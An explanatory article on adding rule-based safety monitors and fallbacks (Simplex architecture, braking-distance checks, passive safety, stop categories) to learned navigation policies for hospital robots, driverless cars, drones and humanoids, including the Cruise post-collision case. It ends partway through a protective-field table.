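# Rule-based safety overrides on learned navigation policies: stopping safely and what it costs

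## Why a learned navigation policy gets a separate safety layer

A learned navigation policy is a controller, usually a neural network, that turns a robot's sensor readings into motion commands or a short planned path. Developers train it from examples or by trial and error instead of programming its behaviour by hand. Warehouse robots, delivery robots and self-driving cars increasingly use these policies. Because a learned policy occasionally makes errors that are hard to predict, designers often add a safety layer, a separate and much simpler rule-based component that checks the policy's commands and can override them. The layer includes a monitor, which determines when to intervene, and a fallback, which is what the robot does next, such as braking to a stop or following a simpler planner.

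### A delivery robot in a hospital corridor

Some robots carry supplies along hospital corridors. *Policy Library CBF* (2026), a paper on run-time safety methods, cites one such system, Toyota's Potaro, and includes a test on a hospital floor plan with narrow corridors.

A policy's inputs and outputs can be compact. The network in *FlashNav* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) takes the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of several directions, the distance and direction of the goal, and the robot's current speed and turning rate. For most wheeled robots, it returns a forward speed and a turning rate, which a low-level controller carries out. A camera can replace the range sensor. In *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (2026), the robot estimates 300 obstacle points from camera images. Its policy outputs a plan for the next five seconds instead of a single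 command. The plan consists of 50 pairs of forward speed and turning rate, with speed capped at 1 m/s.

One of the two main ways to train such a network is imitation learning, in which developers record a competent driver and adjust the network until its commands match the driver's. The camera-based policy just described learned from 278,518 scenes, which came partly from people driving the robot by remote control and partly from a conventional planner with access to lidar, a laser range sensor. The training set can also be much smaller. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a four-wheeled delivery robot that had to learn to drive a corridor about 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide from a handful of human demonstrations.

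In reinforcement learning, the policy tries out actions, normally in simulation, and a reward scores the results. Wang and colleagues give 10 points for reaching the goal, subtract 10 for a collision, and give 2 points per metre of progress on every other step. Training adjusts the network towards behaviour that earns the most points on average. With a simple enough simulator, training takes under 30 seconds on one graphics card.

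Many developers combine imitation learning with reinforcement learning. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), developers of self-driving cars usually first train a policy to drive like a competent human by imitation, then use reinforcement learning on unusual and dangerous cases. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) uses a similar method for indoor robots, penalizing the policy for every point of a proposed path that lands on an obstacle.

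### Good averages and rare errors

Neither method rules out the occasional bad command. An imitating policy learns from good drivers, who seldom get into trouble. If the hospital robot drifts a little too close to the wall, at an angle its human teacher never allowed, few training scenes resemble its situation. Its next command is then more likely to be poor, and the one after that is likely to be worse. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how these errors compound until the vehicle leaves its route or hits something. It also warns that a policy can match recorded human paths closely and still be unsafe, because the comparison never tests whether it can recover from its own mistakes.

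Reinforcement learning does expose the policy to its own mistakes, but it treats a collision as one more penalty in the total reward. Under the rewards above, a habit that causes one collision in a thousand trips lowers the expected score by about 0.02 points plus a little lost progress (ignoring the discount on later rewards), compared with the 10 points earned for arriving. The incentive to remove such a habit shrinks as the collisions it causes become rarer.

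On BARN, a public benchmark of cluttered courses, Wang and colleagues' best policy reached the goal in 94% of 300 simulated trials and collided in the other 6%. A hand-written rule was already cutting the top speed from 2 to 1 m/s whenever an obstacle came within 2.2 metres.

Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI for Intralogistics*, tested learned policies on a real warehouse robot built by Idealworks. The best policy, which steered from a single camera, reached 91.7% of its goals across four scenarios, compared with 100% for Idealworks' conventional lidar-based software. The learned policy never collided on an open floor or in narrow aisles, but it averaged 0.24 collisions per trial on a course of parked robots and trolleys. Testing it only in the easy scenarios would have made it look safer than it was.

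Could the hospital simply test until it was satisfied? Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, work out what that takes. If each trip fails with probability F, independently of the others, then n clean trips in a row happen with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the failure rate lies below F, a tester therefore needs

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

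trips without a single failure. For a rate of one in 10,000 at 95% confidence, that comes to about 30,000 trips.

Published robot tests fall far short of this. Wang and colleagues ran five trials per robot in fixed real-world scenes, and all succeeded. At the same confidence, five successes in five trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. *NavOL* (2026) reports ten successes in ten trials in a corridor, which lowers the bound to 26%. These trials show that the policies work on real hardware, but they provide almost no evidence about rare failures.

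Kalra and Paddock calculate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show that they match the American human fatality rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis have since driven nearly as far, 271 million miles, with nobody at the wheel. But a fleet reaches such totals only after release to the public, and the calculation assumes that no fatal crash occurs and that the system never changes.

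Road data can settle questions about more frequent failures, such as whether robotaxis crash less often than people. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study over roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Before launch, road data cannot settle such questions for a failure too rare to expect during the test period. Every retraining of the policy also restarts the count, so the hospital would need 30,000 trips to validate each new policy, even though replacing one takes half a minute.

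### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers faced a version of this problem in factories in the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that had found a way to improve a plant's yield and quality. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control code had halted production and cost thousands of dollars.

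The standard protection at the time was to run identical software on several computers and take a majority vote. This guards against broken hardware but not against software bugs, since every copy has the same ones. It also makes the software difficult to improve. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade a majority, a bug in the new version makes the whole system fail.

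The Simplex architecture lets controllers give different commands, provided that the controlled system stays within stated safety limits whichever controller is in charge. Its developers built an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller must keep balanced upright, to demonstrate it. They invited audiences to rewrite the control software while it ran, even if the changes introduced bugs. They report that the changes could improve the balancing but never degrade it.

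The best-known version of this idea comes from Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a lecture based on Sha's slides, draws it as three boxes: a complex controller that performs well but that nobody has fully verified, a simple controller that performs worse but that engineers trust, and a safety check with a switch between the two controllers and the machine.

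In the hospital robot, the learned policy is the first component, a routine that brakes to a stop is the second, and the check is the monitor. The policy's commands go to the wheels unchanged as long as they pass the check, and the braking routine takes over when one fails.

The Boeing 777 uses the same arrangement, according to *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008). It normally flies on sophisticated control software written for that aircraft, and it has a backup controller based on the older 747's control laws, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The new software should keep the aircraft within conditions from which the backup could take over.

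### Why the checker is easier to verify than the policy

Simplex depends on safety checks being easier than navigation. Choosing a good path down a busy corridor means weighing doors, beds, trolleys and what people are about to do, and nobody has fully specified how to do it. Checking that a command leaves room to brake takes a few measurements and one inequality.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on such layers, work through the case of a car driving straight at a wall. They separate two sets of states. In the larger set the car has not hit the wall. In the smaller one it has not hit the wall and can still stop in time. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour belongs to the first set only: nothing has happened yet, and a crash is certain. With gap d, speed v and maximum braking a, the smaller set consists of the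 states where

v² ≤ 2ad.

A robot that can brake at 0.5 m/s² and is one metre from a wall may therefore travel at no more than 1 m/s. (A real robot also needs an allowance for reaction time.)

At each control step, the monitor predicts what the robot's position and speed would be one step later under the policy's command, and tests this inequality on the prediction. The robot follows the command if the inequality holds and brakes otherwise.

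If the robot starts in a state from which it can stop safely, every command that passes the safety check leads to another such state, and so does braking. The robot therefore never reaches a state from which a crash is unavoidable.

This argument does not depend on the policy, so it holds for a neural network, a human with a joystick or a random number generator. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification therefore gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes. This directly addresses the testing problem, because the proof about the checker still holds after the policy is retrained, even though the count of clean trips has to restart from zero.

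The proof holds only if several assumptions about the world are true. The brakes must achieve the deceleration a on the actual floor, wet or dry, and the measured gap must be correct. The proof also assumes a stationary obstacle, such as a wall, so moving people, such as nurses, need a further margin. Finally, the robot must be safe at rest. In the hospital test of *Policy Library CBF* it isn't always, because a robot stopped in a narrow corridor blocks the stretchers.

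Sha also sets two conditions for the software: faults in the complex controller must not be able to corrupt the simple one, and the simple one must run on time and work correctly whatever else fails. Sensors or hardware shared by both controllers can violate the first condition. Hobbs and colleagues also say that the safety layer adds to confidence in the main controller and does not replace it.

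### The case against simple rules

The main objection is that a simple rule uses far less information about the scene than the policy does. Abi Hana and colleagues raise it as developers, writing that conventional geometric perception reduces every obstacle to "an occupied cell" on a map. A person and a pallet look the same on such a map, and the map doesn't show which is about to move, so the robot behaves less well around people.

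Nebot and Berrio Perez argue more broadly that cars can face an effectively unlimited range of situations, so engineers can spend years adding rules for rare events and still not cover them all. They point to Tesla, which in 2024 replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single neural network.

Both criticisms are about rules that control the robot's movement, but they also apply to rules that only veto a policy's commands. For example, if a porter in the corridor has seen the robot and is already stepping aside, a policy trained on many such encounters may rightly keep rolling, while a monitor that uses only distance will brake.

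The second part of the objection is that a good safety layer can hide a bad policy. In the Idealworks trials, the best learned policy reached the goal in 83.3% of trials on the course of parked robots and trolleys. That success rate doesn't show that the robot's separate safety laser scanner halted it an average of 4.4 times per trial. With a policy that had never trained on the building, the scanner halted the robot an average of 20.6 times per trial, and the robot still reached the goal in only 6.7% of trials.

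Sha replies to the first part that the layer does not need to understand the scene. He gives the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program they have proved correct and a fast one they cannot verify. They run the fast one, allow it only to rearrange items, and then check that the result is in order. The check is quick and requires no knowledge of how the fast program works. If the result is wrong or late, they run the slow program instead.

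It is harder to tell whether a robot's command is correct than whether a list is sorted, so Sha proposes a less demanding check. The monitor rejects any command that might take the system outside its safe range and accepts all others without verifying that they are correct. For the hospital robot, the safety layer therefore needs accurate information about speed, gap and braking, and doesn't need any about porters.

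The reply is convincing for collisions, and researchers still build on it for far more complex controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer around robots that run on large general-purpose models, arguing that strong benchmark results do not establish that the whole system behaves safely. Abi Hana and colleagues complain about occupied cells, but they do not propose removing the scanner either. They write that a camera-based policy and the scanner must together meet industrial safety requirements before production use.

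A safety layer that has no model of how porters behave will sometimes stop for one who was never in danger, and better physics will not prevent that. The layer can also hide weaknesses in the learned policy, so the developer has to count its interventions and publish them next to the success rate, as Abi Hana and colleagues did.

### False stops and missed hazards

A monitor can make two kinds of error. A false stop is a stop or slowdown when no collision would have followed. A missed hazard is a real danger that the safety layer does not respond to in time. Hobbs and colleagues call these false alarms and missed detections, the two errors of any statistical test.

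With a single threshold, reducing one increases the other. Suppose the monitor halts the hospital robot whenever its measured distance to a person falls below a set value, and suppose the measurements scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 10 cm. A person at 50 cm calls for a stop and a person at 80 cm does not. On a single reading, with normally distributed errors, the rates come out like this:

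| Threshold | Missed hazards (person at 50 cm) | False stops (person at 80 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 55 cm | 31% | 0.6% |
| 65 cm | 7% | 7% |
| 75 cm | 0.6% | 31% |

No row is good in both columns, because the near person and the far person sometimes produce identical readings, and the monitor has no other information to tell them apart. Better information reduces both errors. With the scatter halved to 5 cm, each error falls to about 0.1% at 65 cm. Engineers call a setting like the bottom row conservative because it intervenes early, which causes more false stops but misses fewer hazards.

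Which row to prefer depends on the consequences of each error. Hobbs and colleagues contrast a lift with Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighters that rolls the aircraft level and pulls up when it is about to hit the ground. Lift doors that reopen for no reason annoy people, but they can take the stairs, so the lift's designers can tolerate many false alarms to avoid closing the doors on someone. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot in a study of the system indicated that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off, which would leave them with no protection against hitting the ground.

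## Deciding whether a full stop is the safe response

The usual fallback for slow wheeled machines, such as hospital robots, is a full stop, in which the robot brakes to rest and stays there until some condition allows it to restart. This is usually the right choice indoors but can be the wrong one on a road. Some machines cannot stop at all, such as an F-16 in mid-air, so its safety system pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

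### The case for stopping

A 100 kg robot carries 50 joules of kinetic energy at 1 m/s and 200 joules at 2 m/s. At rest it carries none, so if someone bumps into it, all the collision energy comes from that person. A stopped robot also doesn't need to predict where people will go next. A wheeled robot on a level floor can stay still for hours, even if its battery dies or its computer crashes.

Doing without predictions matters because nobody can predict people's movements with certainty. *Motion Safety with People* (Fraichard, 2015) considers what it would take to guarantee that a robot never collides with anyone. The designer would have to allow for everything each person might do. Someone who moves at up to 2 m/s could be anywhere within 4 metres after two seconds, and anywhere on the ward after a minute. If the robot may only go where nobody could be, it soon has nowhere to go. Planning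 around people's likely movements instead keeps the robot useful, but it reduces the risk of a collision without eliminating it.

The argument uses the concept of an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines this as a state from which a collision eventually follows whatever the robot does. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour is in such a state. So is a parked robot that cannot get out of the way of a runaway trolley in time. If the designer assumes the worst about what people will do, every state of the robot becomes an inevitable collision state, including rest.

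Fraichard therefore proposes a weaker guarantee, arguing that it is "Better [to] guarantee less than guarantee nothing." Passive motion safety (passive safety for short) means that if a collision happens, the robot is already at rest. In an article on self-driving vehicles, Fraichard notes that designers can guarantee this even for a robot that sees only part of its surroundings and has no information about what others will do. If everything that moves followed the same rule, there would be no collisions. Hospital staff do not follow it strictly, but they generally try to avoid collisions.

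### A proof that the robot can always stop

To guarantee passive safety, the monitor only has to look ahead until the robot stops, usually a few seconds at most. The earlier example of a car and a wall involved driving in a straight line, but the same reasoning works for any path.

Call the robot's state stoppable if the robot could brake now and come to rest without touching anything on the way. In every control cycle, the monitor lets the policy's command through only if the robot would touch nothing during the cycle and would end it in a stoppable state. Otherwise the robot brakes. The proof goes one cycle at a time:

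1. The robot starts at rest. Its braking path has no length, so its state is stoppable.
2. Suppose the state is stoppable at the start of a cycle and the command passes. The robot then touches nothing during the cycle and ends it in a stoppable state, because the monitor checked exactly that.
3. Suppose the command fails instead. The robot brakes along a path that is clear. After one cycle it is either at rest or has the remainder of that path ahead of it, so its state is still stoppable.
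4. Every cycle therefore begins and ends in a stoppable state, whatever commands the policy gives.

When people are nearby, the braking path can count as clear only if nobody could reach it, even at top speed, before the robot stops. The robot must also brake along the path that the monitor checked, so if it is turning, it has to keep following the curve as it slows down.

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves several versions of this result with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous physical motion. The robot drives in arcs and brakes along its current arc if it finds no safe new one. The proofs hold for any braking strength, reaction time and obstacle speed, so engineers can insert the figures for their own robot.

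But those figures have to be correct, as the braking figure did in the example of the car and the wall. The time between checks also needs an upper limit, because the monitor can't protect anyone if it doesn't run. And people must not move faster than the engineers assumed.

The sensors must also detect everything that could enter the braking path, but they will not detect a nurse behind a closed door. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove a weaker property for robots with a limited view. The robot must stay within the area it can observe, but it is not responsible for collisions with anything that comes from outside that area.

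Finally, passive safety does not cover what happens after the robot stops. People and vehicles then have to stop or steer around it, and the proof does not guarantee that they can. Mitsch and colleagues warn that a passively safe robot can still "go kamikaze" by stopping where others have no way to avoid it. For example, the hospital robot might stop just behind a blind corner as a porter arrives with a bed. If the bed hits the robot, the guarantee still holds because the robot was at rest.

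They therefore also prove a stronger property, passive friendly safety, in which the robot leaves others enough room to react and brake. A porter who pushes a bed at 1.5 m/s, takes a second to react and can slow it by 1 m/s² needs about 2.6 metres to stop. The robot must leave that distance in addition to the distance it needs itself, so its designers need to know how quickly porters react and how quickly they can slow a bed.

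Pek and Althoff apply similar reasoning to cars in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, and they tested their method on a BMW 7 Series. Before the car follows a planned motion, their software computes a fail-safe trajectory, an emergency path that avoids a collision whatever legal moves other road users make. This path branches off the plan at the last moment when a safe escape is certain to exist. If the software can't find one for a new plan, the car keeps to the last plan it verified, including the emergency path at its end. That path must end in a state the car can hold safely for an unlimited time. Their example is a standstill "in dedicated areas", so a standstill elsewhere may not qualify.

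### Emergency stops, protective stops and stop categories

Machine safety engineers distinguish emergency stops, which a person triggers, usually by pressing a red button, from protective stops, which a sensor triggers, for instance when someone comes too close. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) use both in a test cell they built at Siemens. The cell has an emergency stop button and a light curtain, a row of light beams across its open side that halts the robot when anything breaks a beam.

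When the monitor on a hospital robot brakes for a person, it performs a protective stop. Under the applicable standards, the protective stop is the main safeguard and the emergency stop only supplements it. An emergency stop button works only if someone notices the danger and reaches it in time.

The standard IEC 60204-1, known in Europe as EN 60204-1, sorts stops by what happens to the power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* gives the definitions:

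| Category | During the stop | After the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once, and the machine stops uncontrolled | Power off |
| 1 | Power stays on for controlled braking | Power off |
| 2 | Power stays on for controlled braking | Power on |

A category 0 stop only requires cutting power, so a severed cable has the same effect as a stop command. Engineers can therefore easily make the stop fail-safe, meaning that a fault leads to the safe response by default. But a robot that loses power may coast unless it has brakes that close when the current fails. A category 1 stop makes braking more predictable, but it depends on the motor controller working until the robot is at rest. The proof above must use the braking strength for the robot's stop category.

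wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor manufacturer's reference page, adds that engineers may not use category 2 to shut a machine down in danger. (Rules for robots that work beside people do allow a powered standstill, provided that a safety function monitors it and the power goes off if that function fails.) Categories 0 and 1 both assume that the machine is safe without power.

### Counting a stop as a hazard

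A stop never counts as a failure if the designer lists only collisions. Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a presentation from Amazon Robotics, uses a method that does count stops, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, then works out how each command in the system could lead to a hazard if a controller fails to give it, gives it in the wrong situation or at the wrong time, or continues it for too long.

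Negri's example is a warehouse robot that carries stock among workers at up to 2 m/s. There are three losses: injury or death of a worker, which Negri rates critical, damage to the building or equipment (major), and downtime (moderate). One of the hazards is a robot that touches a worker or comes very close. Another is a robot that is in a restricted zone or unable to move. The commands to stop and to resume then produce four unsafe actions:

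| Unsafe action | Situation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | The software misses a person within braking distance | Injury |
| Late stop | A person is within braking distance, and an overloaded fleet delays the software by 150 milliseconds | Injury |
| Stop that lasts too long | Nobody is there, and the software has misclassified an object | Downtime |
| Restart too soon | A person is still 0.8 metres away | Injury |

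A false stop is therefore in the same list as a missed hazard, with a milder consequence.

Negri's analysis covers badly placed stops with a constraint that the robot must never enter or remain in a restricted zone, and must always be able to move in normal operation. Another constraint is that the robot must stay further from any person than its braking distance. Suppose the robot has strayed into an emergency exit and a worker steps in front of it. It has to stop for the worker and move to clear the exit, and it cannot do both. Ranking the losses doesn't resolve the conflict, because Negri links a robot in a restricted zone to injury as well as to downtime. The designers have to decide in advance which constraint takes priority, or keep the robot from getting into that situation.

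Negri also sets a target that at least 95% of the safety layer's interventions should work and fewer than 2% should create a new hazard. These are goals rather than results, because Amazon is still developing the framework, but under them a stop can count as a failure.

A hospital would have to rate the losses differently from a warehouse. When a warehouse robot halts for a misread shadow, the warehouse loses some working time. The same halt in a narrow hospital corridor could delay a patient on the way to surgery, and the analyst would have to list that delay under injury.

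### Traffic lanes and emergency vehicles

On a road, other people often cannot avoid a stopped machine. A driver at 30 m/s (108 km/h) who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 metres to stop. If a driverless car halts in the lane 80 metres beyond a blind bend, it remains passively safe, but the next driver may be unable to avoid it.

A stopped car can also do harm without anyone hitting it. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. NHTSA (2026) had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares and traffic cones. The regulator rejected the idea that emergency scenes are edge cases and called developers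 to meetings that month to present solutions.

The letter does not name any company or give the cause of any blockage, so it is not evidence that safety layers were responsible. When a car drives into an emergency scene, its safety layer may well not have intervened. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports complaints that relate more directly to stopping. First responder leaders from cities including San Francisco and Austin told regulators that driverless cars were freezing on active roads and that the fleets, particularly Waymo's, were performing worse over time. An observer outside the car cannot tell whether it froze because of a fault or because its fallback worked as designed.

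When a stopped car blocks the road, a fire engine has to wait. A monitor that checks only for collisions will not detect this problem, because no collision is imminent. Designers therefore need a separate rule for emergency vehicles, and the car must still be able to move aside after its safety layer has stopped it.

### Drones and aircraft

A multirotor drone falls if its motors stop, so the closest it can come to a full stop in the air is to hover. Hovering drains the battery and requires working motors, sensors and control software. The drone can therefore hover only for a limited time before it has to land, preferably where nobody is underneath.

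A fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, because its wings produce enough lift only above a minimum forward speed. Its fallback must keep it flying, for example by climbing away from the ground or circling at a safe height until a pilot or another controller takes over.

### Walking robots

A two-legged robot that loses power mid-step falls over and may land on the person it was supposed to protect. Standards for industrial machines treat a machine without power as safe, but a humanoid is safe only while its balance software keeps working. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap.

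Ding and colleagues' test cell measures about 3 by 1.5 metres and contains a Unitree G1 humanoid that picks up and puts down small cubes. Certified equipment detects an intruder and sends a stop command by radio. In an ordinary machine, two heavy-duty switches would then cut the power. The team cites about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours for a Siemens reference design with such switches. The humanoid's own control policy has to bring it to a balanced stand instead, and nobody has established how often that fails.

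If the robot brakes too sharply, it can lose its balance, so beyond some point harder braking makes the stop more dangerous. It can slow down quickly when both feet are on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it has to finish the step first. Ding and colleagues measured between 0.3 and 1 second for the mechanical part of the stop.

Ding and colleagues also interrupted communication with the robot in four different ways, three times each. The robot reached a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. At 95% confidence, twelve successes in twelve trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%. Ding and colleagues do not claim that the complete system is certifiable.

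The stop also does not fit the standard categories well. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1, but say that a firm classification depends on whether and when the power goes off. A stop that keeps the legs powered so that the robot can stand looks more like category 2, which wenglor rules out for shutdowns in dangerous situations.

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined at which points in a task the same model of robot can stop safely. Their stop routine brings the robot to a standing pose with its arms in a fixed position. They recorded the robot taking an object from a conveyor, carrying it away and releasing it. Then they replayed moments from these recordings in simulation and triggered the stop routine at each one.

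When they sampled moments evenly through the recordings, about 35% of the stops ended in a fall or a collision. The risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. Typically the legs stayed still and the upper body hit something as it moved to the fixed pose. An emergency button that triggered this routine during an ordinary task would therefore have failed about a third of the time, mostly for reasons unrelated to balance.

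Sun and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict whether a stop would succeed from the robot's current state. The robot can use such a monitor to stop before it enters a state in which stopping would fail. On five new recordings from the real robot, the network correctly classified 94.1% of the moments when a stop would fail and 70.0% of those when it would succeed.

A more cautious setting caught 99.4% of the unsafe moments in simulation but recognised only 62% of the safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that detection above 99% meets the risk reduction required for SIL 2, the second of four reliability levels for safety functions. But Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, write that a monitor trained on data cannot by itself provide the evidence needed for certification.

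Ding and colleagues have the better case. The 99.4% figure is for predictions about simulated stops in a single task and does not cover faults in the computer or the sensors. The predictions also depend on the floor. In another simulated test, the network's accuracy on unsafe moments fell from 89% to 75% when the researchers increased the friction, because the robot began to trip in ways absent from the training data.

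*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (September 2026) presents Safe-Stop, a method for choosing whether a robot should stop or fall. A learned policy tries to bring the robot to rest, and two estimators predict whether it can succeed. One is trained on the outcomes of the policy's earlier attempts. The other uses the robot's physical state to estimate whether it can still reach a safe stop without failing on the way. The robot stops only if both estimators indicate that stopping is feasible. Otherwise it goes into a damped fall, in which its joints resist the movement.

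The stop policy and the estimators do not depend on what the robot was doing before the stop command. The paper reports that they transfer to different tasks without retraining, and that requiring agreement makes the decisions robust without slowing the robot's reactions.

However, requiring agreement would make the robot fall in some cases where it could have stopped safely. Suppose that each estimator recognised 70% of the feasible stops, like Sun and colleagues' network, and that their errors were independent. Both would recognise only 49% of the feasible stops, so the robot would fall unnecessarily in the other 51%. These false alarms are more serious than those on a wheeled robot, which only delay it by a few seconds.

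Both humanoid methods also depart from the Simplex architecture, because their fallback is itself a learned policy.

### The minimal risk condition and the Cruise collision

When a driverless car cannot continue its trip, it should reach what developers call a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for driving automation, describes this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The roadside is often a better place to stop than a traffic lane, so the car may have to keep driving for a while to get there. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk in this condition need not be minimal, despite the name.

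On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped with her underneath. Koopman reconstructed the next few seconds from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
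| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and find the car already moving |
| 5.8 s | The software registers wheel slip and begins to halt the car |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

The vehicle had dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Without the wheel slip, it might have gone on for 100 feet.

Cruise later explained that the software had classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over might have been reasonable after a minor scrape. But the car's sensors had tracked the pedestrian until 0.3 seconds before the impact. The software then lost track of her, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

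Staying put would have been safer because the software had lost track of a person who had just been in front of the car. The car would have blocked a lane while the remote staff, who were connected within five seconds, assessed the situation. When emergency crews arrived eight minutes after the collision, they asked the staff to keep the car where it was so they could free the woman.

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after a collision. It should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who might be underneath it. He suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking streets may have pushed Cruise's designers to get cars moving again quickly. The pressure to clear the road for ambulances and other traffic could lead other developers to make the same mistake.

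Cruise recalled 950 units of its driving system. According to the recall notice (NHTSA, 2023), the collision software could wrongly make a car try to pull over after a crash, when further movement might injure someone or cause another collision. Krisher (2023) reported for the Associated Press that Cruise cars with the new software would remain stationary in similar cases.

Staying in place after a crash can also be dangerous, because a car left in the lane of a fast road at night may cause a second collision. A sensible default is to hold still after any impact until the sensors or a remote operator have accounted for everyone nearby, and then to clear the lane promptly. Remote staff are therefore part of the safety design, because the risk of another collision grows the longer a car waits for them in the lane.

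The table gives the safe response for each of these cases, assuming that the machine can still carry it out.

| Machine | Setting | Safe response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled indoor robot | Open floor or wide corridor | Full stop | It can stay at rest without power, and people can walk around it |
| Wheeled indoor robot | Narrow corridor or emergency exit | Stop for people, then clear the passage once they are out of the way | A parked robot can block a stretcher or an escape route |
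| Driverless car | Live traffic lane, no collision | Pull over to a safe place if the way is clear | Drivers behind may be unable to stop in time |
| Driverless car | Path of an emergency vehicle | Move aside | A stationary car delays the crew |
| Driverless car | After a collision, with a person unaccounted for | Stay put and call for help | Any movement could drag or crush someone |
| Multirotor drone | In flight | Hover briefly, then land | Hovering uses up the battery, and cutting power causes a fall |
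| Fixed-wing aircraft | In flight | Climb or circle | The wings need forward speed |
| Walking humanoid | Near people | Step into a balanced stand, or make a damped fall if that is impossible | Cutting power in mid-step causes an uncontrolled fall |

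## Calculating how far ahead the robot must be able to stop

A stop protects someone only if the robot has room to complete it. The robot's stopping distance is how far it travels from the moment a hazard appears until it is at rest, including the distance it covers while reacting. Designers calculate this from the robot's speed, brakes and reaction time, then add allowances for factors such as measurement errors and worn brakes. The total is the length of the protective field, the area around the robot in which a detected object triggers a stop.

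### Reaction distance and braking distance

When a hazard appears, the robot keeps moving at speed v while its sensor detects the hazard, its safety computer responds and its brakes engage. If this takes t seconds, the robot covers a reaction distance of vt.

Then it brakes. A robot that loses a metres per second of speed every second needs v/a seconds to stop. Its speed falls evenly from v to zero, so it averages v/2, and the braking distance is v/2 × v/a. Altogether:

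stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

If the robot doubles its speed, it takes twice as long to brake and moves twice as fast on average while braking, so its braking distance quadruples. The reaction distance only doubles.

If the hospital robot travels at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.18 seconds to react and brakes at 1.0 m/s², it covers 0.27 metres before the brakes engage and 1.125 metres while braking, about 1.40 metres in total. With the same reaction time and braking rate, the reaction distance exceeds the braking distance only at speeds below 0.36 m/s.

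Reaction time still deserves attention, partly because some of it is deliberate. Scanners wait for repeated detections before they trigger a stop, and at 1.5 m/s each extra tenth of a second adds 15 cm to the stopping distance. SICK's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* (2021), an article from a safety-sensor manufacturer, puts the effect of such choices at 10 metres or more in some cases. A robot like this one would need almost seven seconds of extra delay to travel that far, so the figure can't apply to it.

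### The length of the protective field

Many indoor robots detect people with a safety laser scanner, which sweeps an infrared beam around in a flat plane close to the floor. The manual for one such scanner, SICK's *S300 Mini* (2022), gives this formula for the length of the protective field:

SL = SA + ZG + ZR + ZF + ZB

SA is the stopping distance, and the other four terms are supplements. For the hospital robot they come to:

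| Term | What it covers | At 1.5 m/s | At 0.75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | Reaction distance plus braking distance | 1,395 mm | 416 mm |
| ZG | General supplement, always 100 mm | 100 mm | 100 mm |
| ZR | Measurement errors caused by reflectors | 0 mm | 0 mm |
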